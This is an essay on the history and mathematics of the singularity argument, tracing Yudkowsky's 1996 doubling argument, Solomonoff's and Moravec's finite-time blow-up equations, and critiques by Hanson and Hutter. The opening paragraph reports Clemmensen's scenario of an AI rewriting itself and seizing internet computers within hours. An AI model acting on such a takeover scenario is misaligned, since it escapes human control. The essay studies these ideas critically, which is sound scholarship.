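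In Clemmensen's scenario, a computer system working with one or more people becomes slightly more creative at technology than the most intelligent human. It rewrites its own software and takes over the computers on the internet within a few hours. It then buys companies and orders more hardware, which would take a human-level mind between a few days and three weeks. Clemmensen even allowed time for manufacturing, which Yudkowsky's short lists leave out. He also thought people should bring about the singularity as early as possible, because more people would die the longer it was delayed. Yudkowsky's Interim Meaning of Life gave the same advice for a different reason.

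The hardware loop had also come up on the list. On 23 September 1996 Hanson quoted Clemmensen's claim that a superintelligence with a computer component could design "ever more powerful hardware and software", leading to a rapid feedback process. Less than two months later Hanson was having much the same argument with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may or may not have read the earlier exchange, but the idea that intelligent machines would build better machines for themselves was already familiar to his readers.

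Less evidence survives about where the infinity came from. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson, Finney wrote that subscribers had discussed several meanings of "singularity" and that some took it to mean "a literally infinite rate of progress". Finney may have been thinking of Yudkowsky, of older discussions or of both. Clemmensen's denial in April suggests that he already expected some readers to take "singularity" literally.

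Other definitions from the time did not involve infinity. Sandberg's *Transhuman Page* quotes one from the Extropians' FAQ, which defines the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. This implies that progress slows afterwards. The page also links to Vinge's essay and to Dani Eder's introduction, *What is the Singularity?*, but a link alone is not evidence that Yudkowsky drew on Eder.

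### What was Yudkowsky's own

The table grades the evidence for each ingredient.

| Ingredient | Earlier source | Evidence that Yudkowsky borrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "singularity" | Vinge | Strong: he named Vinge |
| Smarter minds make still smarter minds, faster | Vinge, after Good | Strong: he credited Vinge's fiction |
| A date from a brain figure and Moore's law | Moravec | Fair: he credited unnamed "others" |
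| Machines that improve their own hardware | Clemmensen | Fair: it was on the list two months earlier |
| A mind that is only faster | Vinge | Weak: a common idea |
| Arrival between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge | Weak: similar dates from the same trend |
| 10^17 operations per second for the brain | Unknown | None |

None of these sources contains the second line of the reply to Hanson, that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. Vinge described a time scale that kept shrinking but gave no figure for it. Moravec gave figures for the doubling time, and in 1976 he described programs whose gains "would improve the very systems being used, causing more speedup", but he didn't work out how much each gain would shorten the wait for the next. Yudkowsky got infinite computing power after four years by applying the doubling time from Moore's law to researchers who run on the computers they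 improve.

Feedback alone would not have given Yudkowsky this result. In the same post of November 1996, Finney described the same feedback, observing that engineers already used faster computers to develop the next ones, but he thought this was why progress was exponential. Moravec later found that the doubling time had been shrinking, from two years after the war to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months in the late 1990s. But he submitted that paper in December 1997, more than a year after Yudkowsky's essay, and his equations for a finite-time singularity date from 1999, so neither can have been a source.

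Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, had already published a model in 1985 in which computing power also reached infinity in finite time. Nothing in the posts and letters of 1996 to 2001 discussed here shows that Yudkowsky knew of it. Yudkowsky went beyond Vinge and Moravec by assuming a fixed subjective doubling time and by claiming that speed alone would be enough. Hanson had asked him to defend the assumption about doubling time.

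## The mathematical case: when shrinking doublings add up to a finite time

Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of subjective time, an assumption Hanson asked about. If it holds, a few lines of algebra prove that computing power reaches infinity in finite time. Solomonoff had reached the same kind of result in 1985 by counting researchers, and Moravec did so in 1999 by starting from the growth of knowledge.

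### The series

Let *T* be the number of subjective years that each doubling takes, and let the AIs start at human speed. The first doubling takes them *T* calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes *T*/2, the one after that *T*/4, and the *n*th takes *T*/2^(*n*−1). Write *S* for the time taken by the first *n* doublings:

*S* = *T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + … + *T*/2^(*n*−1).

Half of this sum is *T*/2 + *T*/4 + … + *T*/2^*n*. It has the same terms as the whole, except that it lacks the *T* at the beginning and has an extra *T*/2^*n* at the end. Subtracting the half from the whole therefore leaves *S*/2 = *T* − *T*/2^*n*, which gives

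*S* = 2*T* − *T*/2^(*n*−1).

The term on the right is the length of the latest doubling. It shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total gets as close as we like to 2*T* but never exceeds it. If *T* is two years, the limit is four years, the figure Yudkowsky gave in his reply to Hanson.

The total can be finite even if the waits don't halve exactly. If each wait is a fixed fraction *q* of the one before, the same subtraction gives a total of *T*/(1 − *q*), which is finite for any *q* below 1. Waits that shrink by only 10% each time add up to 10*T*, or twenty years.

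Shrinking waits don't always add up to a finite time, though. Suppose the waits are *T*, *T*/2, *T*/3, *T*/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The third and fourth waits together exceed *T*/2, as do the next four, the eight after those, and so on without end. With *T* at two years, the AIs would complete about 12,000 doublings in the first twenty years. Their speed would then be a number with thousands of digits, but it would still be finite on that date and every later one.

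### Why continuous improvement gives 2.9 years instead of four

The series includes the assumption that the AIs work at their old speed until they finish a machine twice as fast, and only then move onto it. If they upgraded after every small improvement, they would benefit from each one sooner. In the extreme case, their speed would rise continuously as the research goes on.

Write *s* for the AIs' speed, with 1 for human speed, and *τ* for their subjective time. Moore's law in subjective time is *s* = 2^(*τ*/*T*), and the rate of growth is

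*ds/dτ* = (ln 2/*T*) *s*,

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. So far this is ordinary exponential growth. But a mind running at speed *s* lives through *s* subjective years in each calendar year, so its progress per calendar year is *s* times as great:

*ds/dt* = (ln 2/*T*) *s*².

This is easiest to solve using 1/*s*, the calendar time the AIs take to do a year's thinking. Its rate of change is −(1/*s*²) × *ds/dt*, which equals the constant −ln 2/*T*, so 1/*s* falls in a straight line from 1. It reaches zero at *t* = *T*/ln 2, when the speed becomes infinite. This takes 2.9 years if the doubling time is two years, and 2.2 years if it is eighteen months.

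The smooth curve through Yudkowsky's doublings follows the same kind of equation, with a constant of 1/4. In the continuous version the constant is larger, about 0.35, because the AIs begin to think faster than humans during the first doubling. They finish it in about 1.4 years instead of two, and every later doubling is shorter by the same proportion.

The date depends on how often the AIs upgrade. If they move to new machines each time speed has risen by a factor *g*, the total time is *T* × log₂ *g* × *g*/(*g* − 1). The table uses a doubling time *T* of two subjective years throughout.

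| AIs upgrade when speed has risen by a factor of | Wait for the first upgrade | Speed becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 10 days | 2.9 years |
| 1.1 | 3.3 months | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10 | 6.6 years | 7.4 years |

Yudkowsky's four-year figure therefore depends partly on a convenient choice of step, but computing power still reaches infinity in finite time with a larger one. Even if researchers upgrade only after a tenfold gain, they get there within eight years.

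Real research is also irregular. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues modelled improvements that arrive at random, at an average rate that depends on how capable the AI already is. In their model, randomness affects when the infinity comes but not whether it comes. If each random improvement is a whole doubling, and the average wait starts at two years and halves each time, their formulas give a mean time to infinity of four years, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the wait for the first doubling. The later waits are so short that even a very unlucky one hardly changes the date.

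Li and colleagues used slower acceleration in their example, which is about AI software. The doubling time starts at 4.5 months, and each doubling time is about 76% of the previous one. Infinity comes after 19 months on average if progress arrives in whole doublings, and after 16.7 months if it is continuous. This gap has the same cause as the one between four years and 2.9, but it is narrower because the speed-up within each doubling is smaller. They offered these figures to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

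### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's post, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) described a series of milestones, including a machine that could solve problems about as well as a human in fields such as mathematics and science. Solomonoff thought it would take little more than ten years after that to build ten thousand copies, which would roughly equal the world's computer science community. Computing costs were then halving about every four years, and he expected them to halve every two years if there were twice as many researchers.

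He put this into two equations:

*dc/dt* = *Rx*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*.

In these equations, *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines with the capacity of the whole human community, and when *R* is 0.1, it buys a tenth of that. The community grows by whatever the money will buy in the first equation, and computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size in the second. A community that stayed at its original size would double *x* every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

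The equations combine into one. The rate at which *dc/dt* itself changes is *R* × *dx/dt*. By the second equation this equals *R* × *Acx*, which by the first is *Ac* × *dc/dt*. But *Ac* × *dc/dt* is also the rate at which *Ac*²/2 changes. The difference between *dc/dt* and *Ac*²/2 therefore never changes, and the starting values give

*dc/dt* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates, and the community grows in the same way as the speed of Yudkowsky's AIs. It reaches infinity at a finite time for any positive *R*. That time is the sum, as *c* goes from 1 to infinity, of each small increase in *c* divided by the rate at which *c* is then growing. This integral has an exact solution, which gives values slightly below the ones Solomonoff printed.

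| Spending rate *R* | Years to infinity, as printed | Years to infinity, by integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

All three printed figures are five to seven weeks too late. Solomonoff didn't give his method, but he may have solved the equation on a computer in small fixed steps. That would produce errors of this sort, because each step uses the growth rate from its beginning, before the latest gains. The errors don't affect his argument. Cutting the spending, *R*, a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because cheaper computing makes up for much of the missing money.

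Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost $100 billion. Forty years of halvings would reduce that to $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to an *R* of 0.1, and the infinity follows eleven years later, in about 2036.

He did not believe that computing power would become infinite. Infinite values in science, he wrote, usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations" as the infinite point approaches. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. So far it had done so only because engineers had introduced radically new technologies, moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming for several more tenfold improvements. Beyond that, people had only "a faith based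 on performance of the past".

Solomonoff forecast that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his model, with *R* at 0.1, the community doubles after 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. At that point a dollar must buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, which takes thirteen doublings. At the old pace there would have been fewer than three. The model reaches infinity six weeks later. The equations don't have to hold all the way to infinity for his forecast to come true, but they do have to hold through those thirteen doublings.

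Chalmers credited Solomonoff with the argument for what he called a "speed explosion", and noted that Solomonoff's article also describes a "population explosion" of AI researchers. The equations describe the population explosion, in which researchers become more numerous as machines get cheaper, and none of them needs to think faster than a person. This growth also depends on someone buying the machines, so if *R* is zero, *c* stays at 1 for ever. Yudkowsky's AIs, by contrast, speed themselves up by moving onto the machines they have designed.

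Many researchers can replace fast ones only if they can divide the work. In an afterthought to the article, Solomonoff argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*. His reason was that the parts of one large machine would have rapid and complete access to each other, while two human scientists can share ideas only by talking. If he was right, the infinity would come even sooner than in his table.

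### Moravec's equations

In both Yudkowsky's version and Solomonoff's, the AIs begin the research at a definite moment. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let them join gradually. He used two quantities, the world's technical knowledge *W* and the speed and memory of computers *V*, and chose the units so that no constants appear. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the power of computers:

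*V* = exp(*W*).

Yudkowsky was thinking of discoveries that work independently. A better sorting method might give the same result with half the computation. A simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, three such discoveries would make computers eight times as powerful.

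Moravec then considered who produces the knowledge.

- If a constant number of humans do it unaided, *dW/dt* = 1. Knowledge grows steadily, and *V* = exp(*t*), which is Moore's law.
- If only computers do it, at a rate proportional to their speed, *dW/dt* = *V*. The solution is *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* counts up from negative values, and *V* becomes infinite at *t* = 0.
- If humans carry on at their steady pace and computers add to their work, *dW/dt* = 1 + *V*. The solution is *V* = 1/(exp(−*t*) − 1), which also becomes infinite at *t* = 0.

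The version with computers alone is the continuous form of Yudkowsky's argument. Since *V* is the exponential of *W*, *V* grows at a rate of *V* × *dW/dt*, which is *V*².

Moravec considered the combined version the most realistic. Unlike the other two models, it does not require anyone to name the day on which AIs take over, because *V* grows exponentially while the computers' contribution is small and hyperbolically once it is large. If Moore's law has a two-year doubling time, the infinity comes exactly two years after the computers' contribution equals that of the humans. An observer before that point would have trouble predicting the infinity. When the computers contribute a tenth as much as the humans, growth is only 10% faster than Moore's law, but the infinity is less than seven years away.

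Moravec thought *V* = exp(*W*) was "surely too optimistic". New discoveries often make old ones obsolete or weaken their effect, and searching through a larger body of knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. Computing power still reached infinity in finite time when he replaced *W* in the exponential by its square root or its fourth root. When he set *V* = *W*, so that computing power was merely proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and no longer reached infinity in finite time.

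He had expected the other formulas in that region to avoid infinity in finite time too, and was surprised to find that even *V* = *W*² produces it. This formula applies if each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. With humans contributing as before, knowledge follows *W* = tan(*t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches π/2, about 1.57.

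In 1999 Moravec could not solve the equations for the territory between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*². He found a simpler route four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (*n* + 1)/*n* and solved

*dx/dt* = *x*^((*n*+1)/*n*), with *x* = 1 at the start.

The solution is *x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 2 means *n* = 1, so *x* becomes infinite at time 1. With an exponent of 1.1 this happens at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. The time gets later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it remains finite until the exponent reaches 1, where the formula becomes ordinary exponential growth.

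The boundary at an exponent of 1 is mathematically sharp, but it matters less in practice than that suggests. With an exponent of 2, a quantity has only doubled halfway through the time it takes to become infinite. With an exponent of 1.01, it has grown by a factor of about 10^30 at the halfway point, and plain exponential growth would have multiplied it by about 5 × 10^21 in the same time. No real technology could follow either of those last two curves that far, so the difference between exponents of 1 and 1.01 matters little in practice, whereas the difference between 1 and 2 is enormous.

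### The general test

All these results are instances of one rule. Suppose a quantity *x* grows at a rate that depends only on its present size, so that *dx/dt* = *f*(*x*), and *f* is positive. To cross a small interval of width *dx*, it needs a time of *dx* divided by *f*(*x*). The time it takes to reach infinity is the sum of all these crossing times, from the starting value upwards:

∫ *dx*/*f*(*x*).

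If the integral converges to a finite value, the quantity reaches infinity at that time. Otherwise, it is finite on every date. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) states this as a well-known condition of the type named after the mathematician William Osgood. The series that sums to 2*T* is the same calculation done in steps, with one term for each doubling.

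The table applies the test to several growth rules, with *x* starting at 1. The two rules with logarithms come from Moravec, who was looking for the slowest growth that still reaches infinity in finite time.

| Rate of growth *f*(*x*) | Value of the integral | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | no limit | exponential growth |
| *x*(1 + log *x*) | no limit | double exponential growth |
| *x*(1 + log *x*)² | 1 | infinite at time 1 |
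| *x*^1.1 | 10 | infinite at time 10 |
| *x*² | 1 | infinite at time 1 |

Double exponential growth is the exponential of an exponential. It is the smooth counterpart of the waits *T*, *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on, because its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings already completed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later popularised the singularity, preferred growth of this kind. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued that a network's total value to its *n* users grows like *n* log *n*. He found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 theoretically, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because he thought infinite information was unlikely. The argument about networks is a real reason to doubt the higher exponents, but the unlikelihood of an infinity is a weak one.

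Some economists have made a stricter version of Kurzweil's second argument. They required any plausible theory to keep knowledge finite at all future times and above zero at all finite past times. Among rules of the form *dx/dt* = *gx*^*p*, only exact exponential growth (*p* = 1) meets both requirements. Sandberg objected that a highly simplified model can be useful without holding for all time. He seems right, since the Doomsday formula for world population was useful for describing centuries of data, even though the date on which it predicted an infinite population, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

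The integral also shows that a small change to the growth rule can remove the infinity. If *x* grows at the rate *x*² until it reaches a billion, and exponentially after that, the integral no longer converges, so *x* is finite on every date. The curve is the same as before up to a billion, which it reaches only a billionth of a time unit before the original curve becomes infinite. Whether a growth rule leads to infinity depends entirely on what happens at sizes beyond any that people could observe. From evidence about real computers, we can at most learn how long the growth keeps accelerating.

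### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

The AI theorist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called this the "most compelling argument for the emergence of a singularity". He based it on what he named Solomonoff's law, and quoted the later wording of Yudkowsky's essay as a succinct description. He also noted that if the argument is sound, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

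Hutter nevertheless denied that the argument establishes an intelligence explosion. He used "speed explosion" to mean a rapid increase in computing resources, which need not produce Good's intelligence explosion. To separate the two, he imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world and asked what would happen if extra computing power sped up the minds and their world equally.

The simulation's inhabitants would not notice it speeding up. Suppose one of them times a falling stone with a clock and gets two seconds. If the whole simulation runs a thousand times faster, the stone falls, the clock ticks and the observer's brain works a thousand times faster. The clock still shows two seconds, and no other measurement made inside the simulation could reveal the speedup. If the speed rises hyperbolically, the inhabitants' infinite future fits into a finite time outside, and they live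 through all of it at what seems to them a normal pace. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world. They would see the people there become slower but, as Hutter put it, "not dumber", until everything outside came to a halt.

Speed is a relation between two clocks, as in Finney's example of people who all live ten times as fast. Computing power becomes infinite only by the outside clock, which is why nobody inside experiences anything unusual. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, but it limits what the argument can prove. An outside observer would see centuries of work arrive in days, but the mathematics doesn't imply that the work would be better than what people would have done in those centuries.

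The thought experiment also describes the one case in which only subjective time matters, because everything the simulated researchers use, including their laboratories, speeds up with them. AIs that design real chips depend on factories outside the simulation, which do not speed up with them.

Hutter expected some gain in intelligence if the minds sped up and their surroundings didn't. Each mind would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But it would also receive less new information per hour of thinking, and he suspected that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information. Speeding up only the surroundings would make decisions better informed but less carefully reasoned.

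Some tasks leave no room for greater intelligence. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy to learn, and in a world containing only that game, a speed explosion would just produce the same perfect moves faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no computer could search far enough to find it. Hutter used chess to show that an infinity can be an effect of the measuring scale. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and the best program at time *t* scores *t*. Scores then approach 1 as *t* approaches 1, with no explosion. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − *t*), their measured intelligence goes to infinity at time 1, although they play the same games.

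Computing speed can be measured in operations per second, but intelligence has no agreed unit. A predicted date for infinite speed is therefore a clearer claim than a predicted date for infinite intelligence.

Chalmers agreed that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, but thought they would work well together. He imagined machines that take two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If that can go on forever, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. After twenty generations, the machines are about a million times as fast but only 6.7 times as intelligent. If the intelligence gains instead halved each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, speed would still become infinite after four years, but intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

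### Where the disagreement lies

Yudkowsky's six premises together imply his conclusion, because the series adds up to 2*T*. But no physical computer can be infinitely fast, so at least one premise must fail somewhere along the curve. The dispute is about which premise fails and how early.

The most doubtful premise is the one Hanson questioned, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Solomonoff's model assumes this premise, since a constant *A* means that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same number of researcher-years, so the model isn't independent support for it. The same is true of Moravec's *V* = exp(*W*), in which every doubling takes the same addition to knowledge. Moravec's weaker formulas are more helpful to Yudkowsky. With *V* = *W*², each doubling takes about 41% more new knowledge than the one before, and computing power still becomes infinite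 in finite time. Yudkowsky's conclusion can therefore hold even if the premise is false as he stated it, provided that the work per doubling grows by a constant factor smaller than two.

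## Yudkowsky's own defence: an illustration and a lower bound

Yudkowsky began to disown the argument within days of publishing it. The *Fortune* interview that prompted his open letter of 28 November 1996 was with Marc Andreessen of the browser company Netscape, as a post headed *MEDIA* on the list shows. After giving Andreessen the six lines, Yudkowsky said that the essay expanded on them and that the arguments were "totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic, since bacteria multiplying in a dish don't end up heavier than the world four days later, and also too pessimistic, since bacteria have no minds.

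Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint a 1986 passage in which the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler says a bacterium can copy itself in about 1,000 seconds under good conditions. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so at that rate its descendants would outweigh the Earth after about 132 doublings, or a day and a half. At 43 minutes per doubling, it would take four days. This never happens, because the colony runs out of food. Bacterial growth is also only exponential, whereas Yudkowsky's computers would have to keep doubling at an ever faster pace.

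Yudkowsky didn't explain why it matters that bacteria can't think. Presumably he meant that a colony can't look for another source of food, whereas researchers who reach the limit of one technology can invent another. That is a fair point, but a new technology only raises the limit, so the growth may go much further than a colony's would but still has to stop somewhere.

Two days later, Yudkowsky nevertheless put the doubling argument first in his outline for a pamphlet, as the "easiest argument to understand" and an "attention-catcher". When Finney doubted the date of 2025, Yudkowsky replied that the changes might well come before the turn of the century, and that his essay had said so. So he was already treating 2025 as a late date.

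Damien Sullivan, the subscriber who signed as Twirlip of Greymist, objected that the argument was also the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky answered in capitals that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering", the design of ideas that spread. Sullivan sensibly warned him that the people most worth reaching were the most likely to think the claim through, and that disbelieving it would make them doubt the rest of the pamphlet. Yudkowsky had told Andreessen that the argument was implausible, but that caveat appears in neither the outline nor the opening that Papworth copied in 2005.

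### What Yudkowsky told Hanson in September 1998

Yudkowsky gave his fullest defence almost two years later. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. On the 17th, Yudkowsky called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from a computing researcher who could describe exactly how to reach a given level of power. His own hypothesis was that an AI around five times as intelligent as a human would advance very quickly to nanotechnology and then to billions of times human intelligence.

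Hanson quoted the essay's doubling passage to the list the next day. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, in which each gain helps to produce the next, and that it wasn't plausible as a scenario. He said that nothing justified assuming that an eighteen-month doubling time would continue for ever, or that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. His main objection was that the passage ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, which was why he had called the projection pessimistic, by which he meant slow.

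Yudkowsky expected the actual process to be much faster. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later, compared with three or four years in the doubling argument. He said he believed in the singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it". This suggests that he was sincere in calling the doubling argument a slow case, since his own belief didn't depend on it.

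An illustration can show clearly how feedback works even if its premises are false, but a lower bound has to be true, because it is a claim that progress will be at least as fast as the argument predicts. Yudkowsky conceded that the constant doubling time was unjustified, which protected his argument as an illustration but weakened it as a lower bound.

### The least-case argument

Yudkowsky's term for the lower bound was a "least-case argument". He compared it to an argument about uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer. Even if nobody ever wrote an AI, people could run a copied brain, or a whole community of them, on faster and faster processors. The day before, he had labelled this the "if all else fails" argument. The doubling passage makes the same move with AIs that are no more intelligent than people. Put in steps, his reasoning was roughly this:

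1. After a million or a billion more years of progress, the world would be beyond our understanding.
2. Anyone who accepts this already believes that such a change is possible, and disagrees only about how long it will take.
3. The expectation that it will take very long comes from experience of human researchers, whose brains run at a fixed speed.
4. AIs can run faster, and can fit a great many subjective years into one calendar year.
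5. Their research makes computers faster still, so the pace of human progress is no longer a guide.
6. The change could therefore come within a few calendar years, even if AIs never think any better than people do.
7. Better thinking, nanotechnology or quantum computing would bring it sooner.

The argument doesn't depend on computing power reaching infinity. A mind running at a billion times human speed lives through a million subjective years in under nine hours and a billion in one calendar year. Reaching that speed takes thirty doublings, which is only sixty subjective years of research at two years per doubling.

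Finney remarked in 1996 that people from only a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do incomprehensible, which gives some support to the opening step. If a few thousand years of ordinary human thought can change that much, a million probably can too. But those few thousand years also included harvests, voyages and experiments. A million subjective years inside a fast computer include only nine hours of events in the outside world, so they aren't interchangeable with years of human history.

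### Whether it is a lower bound

Hanson replied the same day. He and Sullivan had criticised the scenario on the list, and Hanson thought it might be "greatly optimistic on other counts". Yudkowsky would have to answer those criticisms before anyone could accept the scenario as "a plausible lower bound on future growth rates".

This was the right test, because a lower bound can safely leave out things that would speed progress up. But a single assumption that overstates progress can invalidate the bound, however many cautious assumptions accompany it. The table sorts the main simplifications by whether they make the projected date earlier or later.

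| Simplification | Effect on the projected date | Safe in a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs think faster but no better | Too late | Yes |
| No nanotechnology or quantum computing | Too late, if either one works | Yes |
| The number of AI researchers stays the same | Too late | Yes |
| AIs upgrade only after a full doubling | Too late | Yes |
| Every doubling takes two subjective years | Too early, if the work grows | No |
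| Factories supply new chips instantly | Too early | No |

Yudkowsky had good grounds for the top row. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, he argued that an AI with all human abilities would be well beyond human, because it would combine them with a computer's speed at routine calculation. He imagined the chess champion Kasparov merged with Deep Blue. The merged Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have examined a million moves a fraction of a second later.

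The assumption about work per doubling weakens the argument most. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AIs are also twice as fast each time, every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is only exponential. A millionfold increase in speed, or twenty doublings, then takes forty years. If the work triples each time, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and twenty doublings take about 13,000 years. Yudkowsky gave no reason to rule out either case.

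Slow manufacturing is a less serious problem. Suppose the factories need three months to produce each new generation of chips, however fast its designers think. After four years the AIs have completed two doublings instead of infinitely many. Each doubling takes at least three months, so computing power never becomes infinite, but it still grows a millionfold after nine years. Yudkowsky's answer to slow factories was nanotechnology, but he can't use it here because the least-case argument is supposed to work without nanotechnology.

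In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (1998), Yudkowsky allowed for a slower case than his least case. He wrote that an AI might reach human-level ability and stay there for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, before it broke through. He guessed that ten years was the upper limit. That passage concerns a single AI rewriting its own program, not a community of AI chip designers, so it doesn't contradict the doubling argument outright. Still, it is odd to call three or four years the least case while allowing ten for a machine of similar ability.

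Hanson also asked for a technical analysis of the timing, but Yudkowsky refused to supply equations. He wrote that he could fake a graph of power, intelligence and speed from past trends, but that it would be "a statistical lie", and that he had enough confidence in his rough models without one. The refusal was honest, but it left the lower bound without support, because a claim that progress will be *at least* so fast is quantitative.

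### What remains without the infinity

The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that the feedback argument holds even if the infinity and the four-year figure are wrong. Take again the case in which every doubling needs twice as much work as the last. A fixed group of human researchers would need two years for the first doubling, four for the next and eight for the one after, and would finish the twentieth after about two million years. AIs that speed up with their own computers would finish it after forty years. This assumes that the work is all thinking, but the gap is so large that the AIs would still be far ahead even if they spent a good deal of time waiting.

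Yudkowsky (2008) made the general point in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined Intel's engineers as uploads running on the chips they designed, and said at once that this was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He took whatever course one expects chip technology to follow with human engineers, including its stalls and its eventual end, and replaced calendar years with subjective ones. A ten-year stall would then last ten subjective years, which is less than four days for engineers who run a thousand times faster than humans. Physical limits would still apply, but the uploads would reach them sooner.

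The post also answers an objection that Sullivan raised in 1998. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and this had produced only exponential growth, so Sullivan asked why AIs would make the growth "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky replied a decade later that using computers is very different from running on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years out of date, the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to about nineteen, and that computers from ten years in the future would cut it to about seventeen. But if the engineers were uploads, chips six doublings ahead would make them progress 64 times as fast.

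He admitted that he didn't work at Intel, and a commenter objected that designers couldn't simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines. The distinction holds even if his guesses were off by several months. The larger gap in his reply is that he assumed the factories, the robots and even the customers sped up along with the engineers. His reply deals with stalls in research, but it doesn't show that factories could keep up.

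Positive feedback also doesn't guarantee dramatic growth. Someone who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest has positive feedback, but waits more than seventeen years for the money to double. A post on CITP, the blog of a Princeton technology policy centre, used a savings account to make a similar point about exponential growth. It also cited computer chess, where ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. The same improvement might look steeper on a different scale, as Hutter showed, but the example does count against assuming that results must improve explosively when speed does.

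In 1998 Yudkowsky cited sexual selection and competition between technical standards as cases in which feedback pushes things to "unreasonable" extremes. Both are consistent with a large but finite change, since a peacock's tail, for example, becomes very long and then stops growing.

Yudkowsky needed only a finite change. In an October 1997 post he had guessed that nanotechnology would level off at about a quadrillion times the computing speed of the day, and wrote that he didn't care what sort of curve led there. By the figures in the six lines, that ceiling is ten billion times the speed of a human brain. The doubling series would reach it about a hundredth of a second before reaching infinity, so the ceiling makes no practical difference to the date. But he hadn't quite given up on infinity. In the same post he claimed he could think of two ways to build infinitely fast chips with existing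 technology, one of them for a couple of million dollars.

### Yudkowsky's later distance from Moore's law

By 2008 Yudkowsky was calling Moore's law "a red herring". He didn't think anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive, and he thought that considering only faster researchers left out the interesting part, which was better minds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) proposed that each side of the debate state formally what return it expected from investing in greater intelligence, much as Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to do in 1998. More recent versions of the feedback argument often leave out hardware. For example, the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* relies on AI systems improving AI software.

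Yudkowsky eventually declared on his website that everything he had written up to 2002 was obsolete, which includes every version of the essay discussed here. He wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

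## Does each doubling take the same amount of work?

In a short reply on 17 November 1996, Hanson asked for an argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years and objected that "computer power does not equal smartness". Other subscribers took up both points. Michael Lorrey defended Moore's law, noting that manufacturers used the eighteen-month figure to time their products. That supports Yudkowsky's premise about human engineers, which Hanson had not disputed.

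William Kitchen gave a better answer. He agreed with Yudkowsky about smartness, because the scenario begins with computers already about as intelligent as people, and after that speed alone is enough. He also understood the reasoning behind the two subjective years. Human designers don't get faster as computers improve, but if they did, it would be natural to expect each improvement to take the same amount of their own time.

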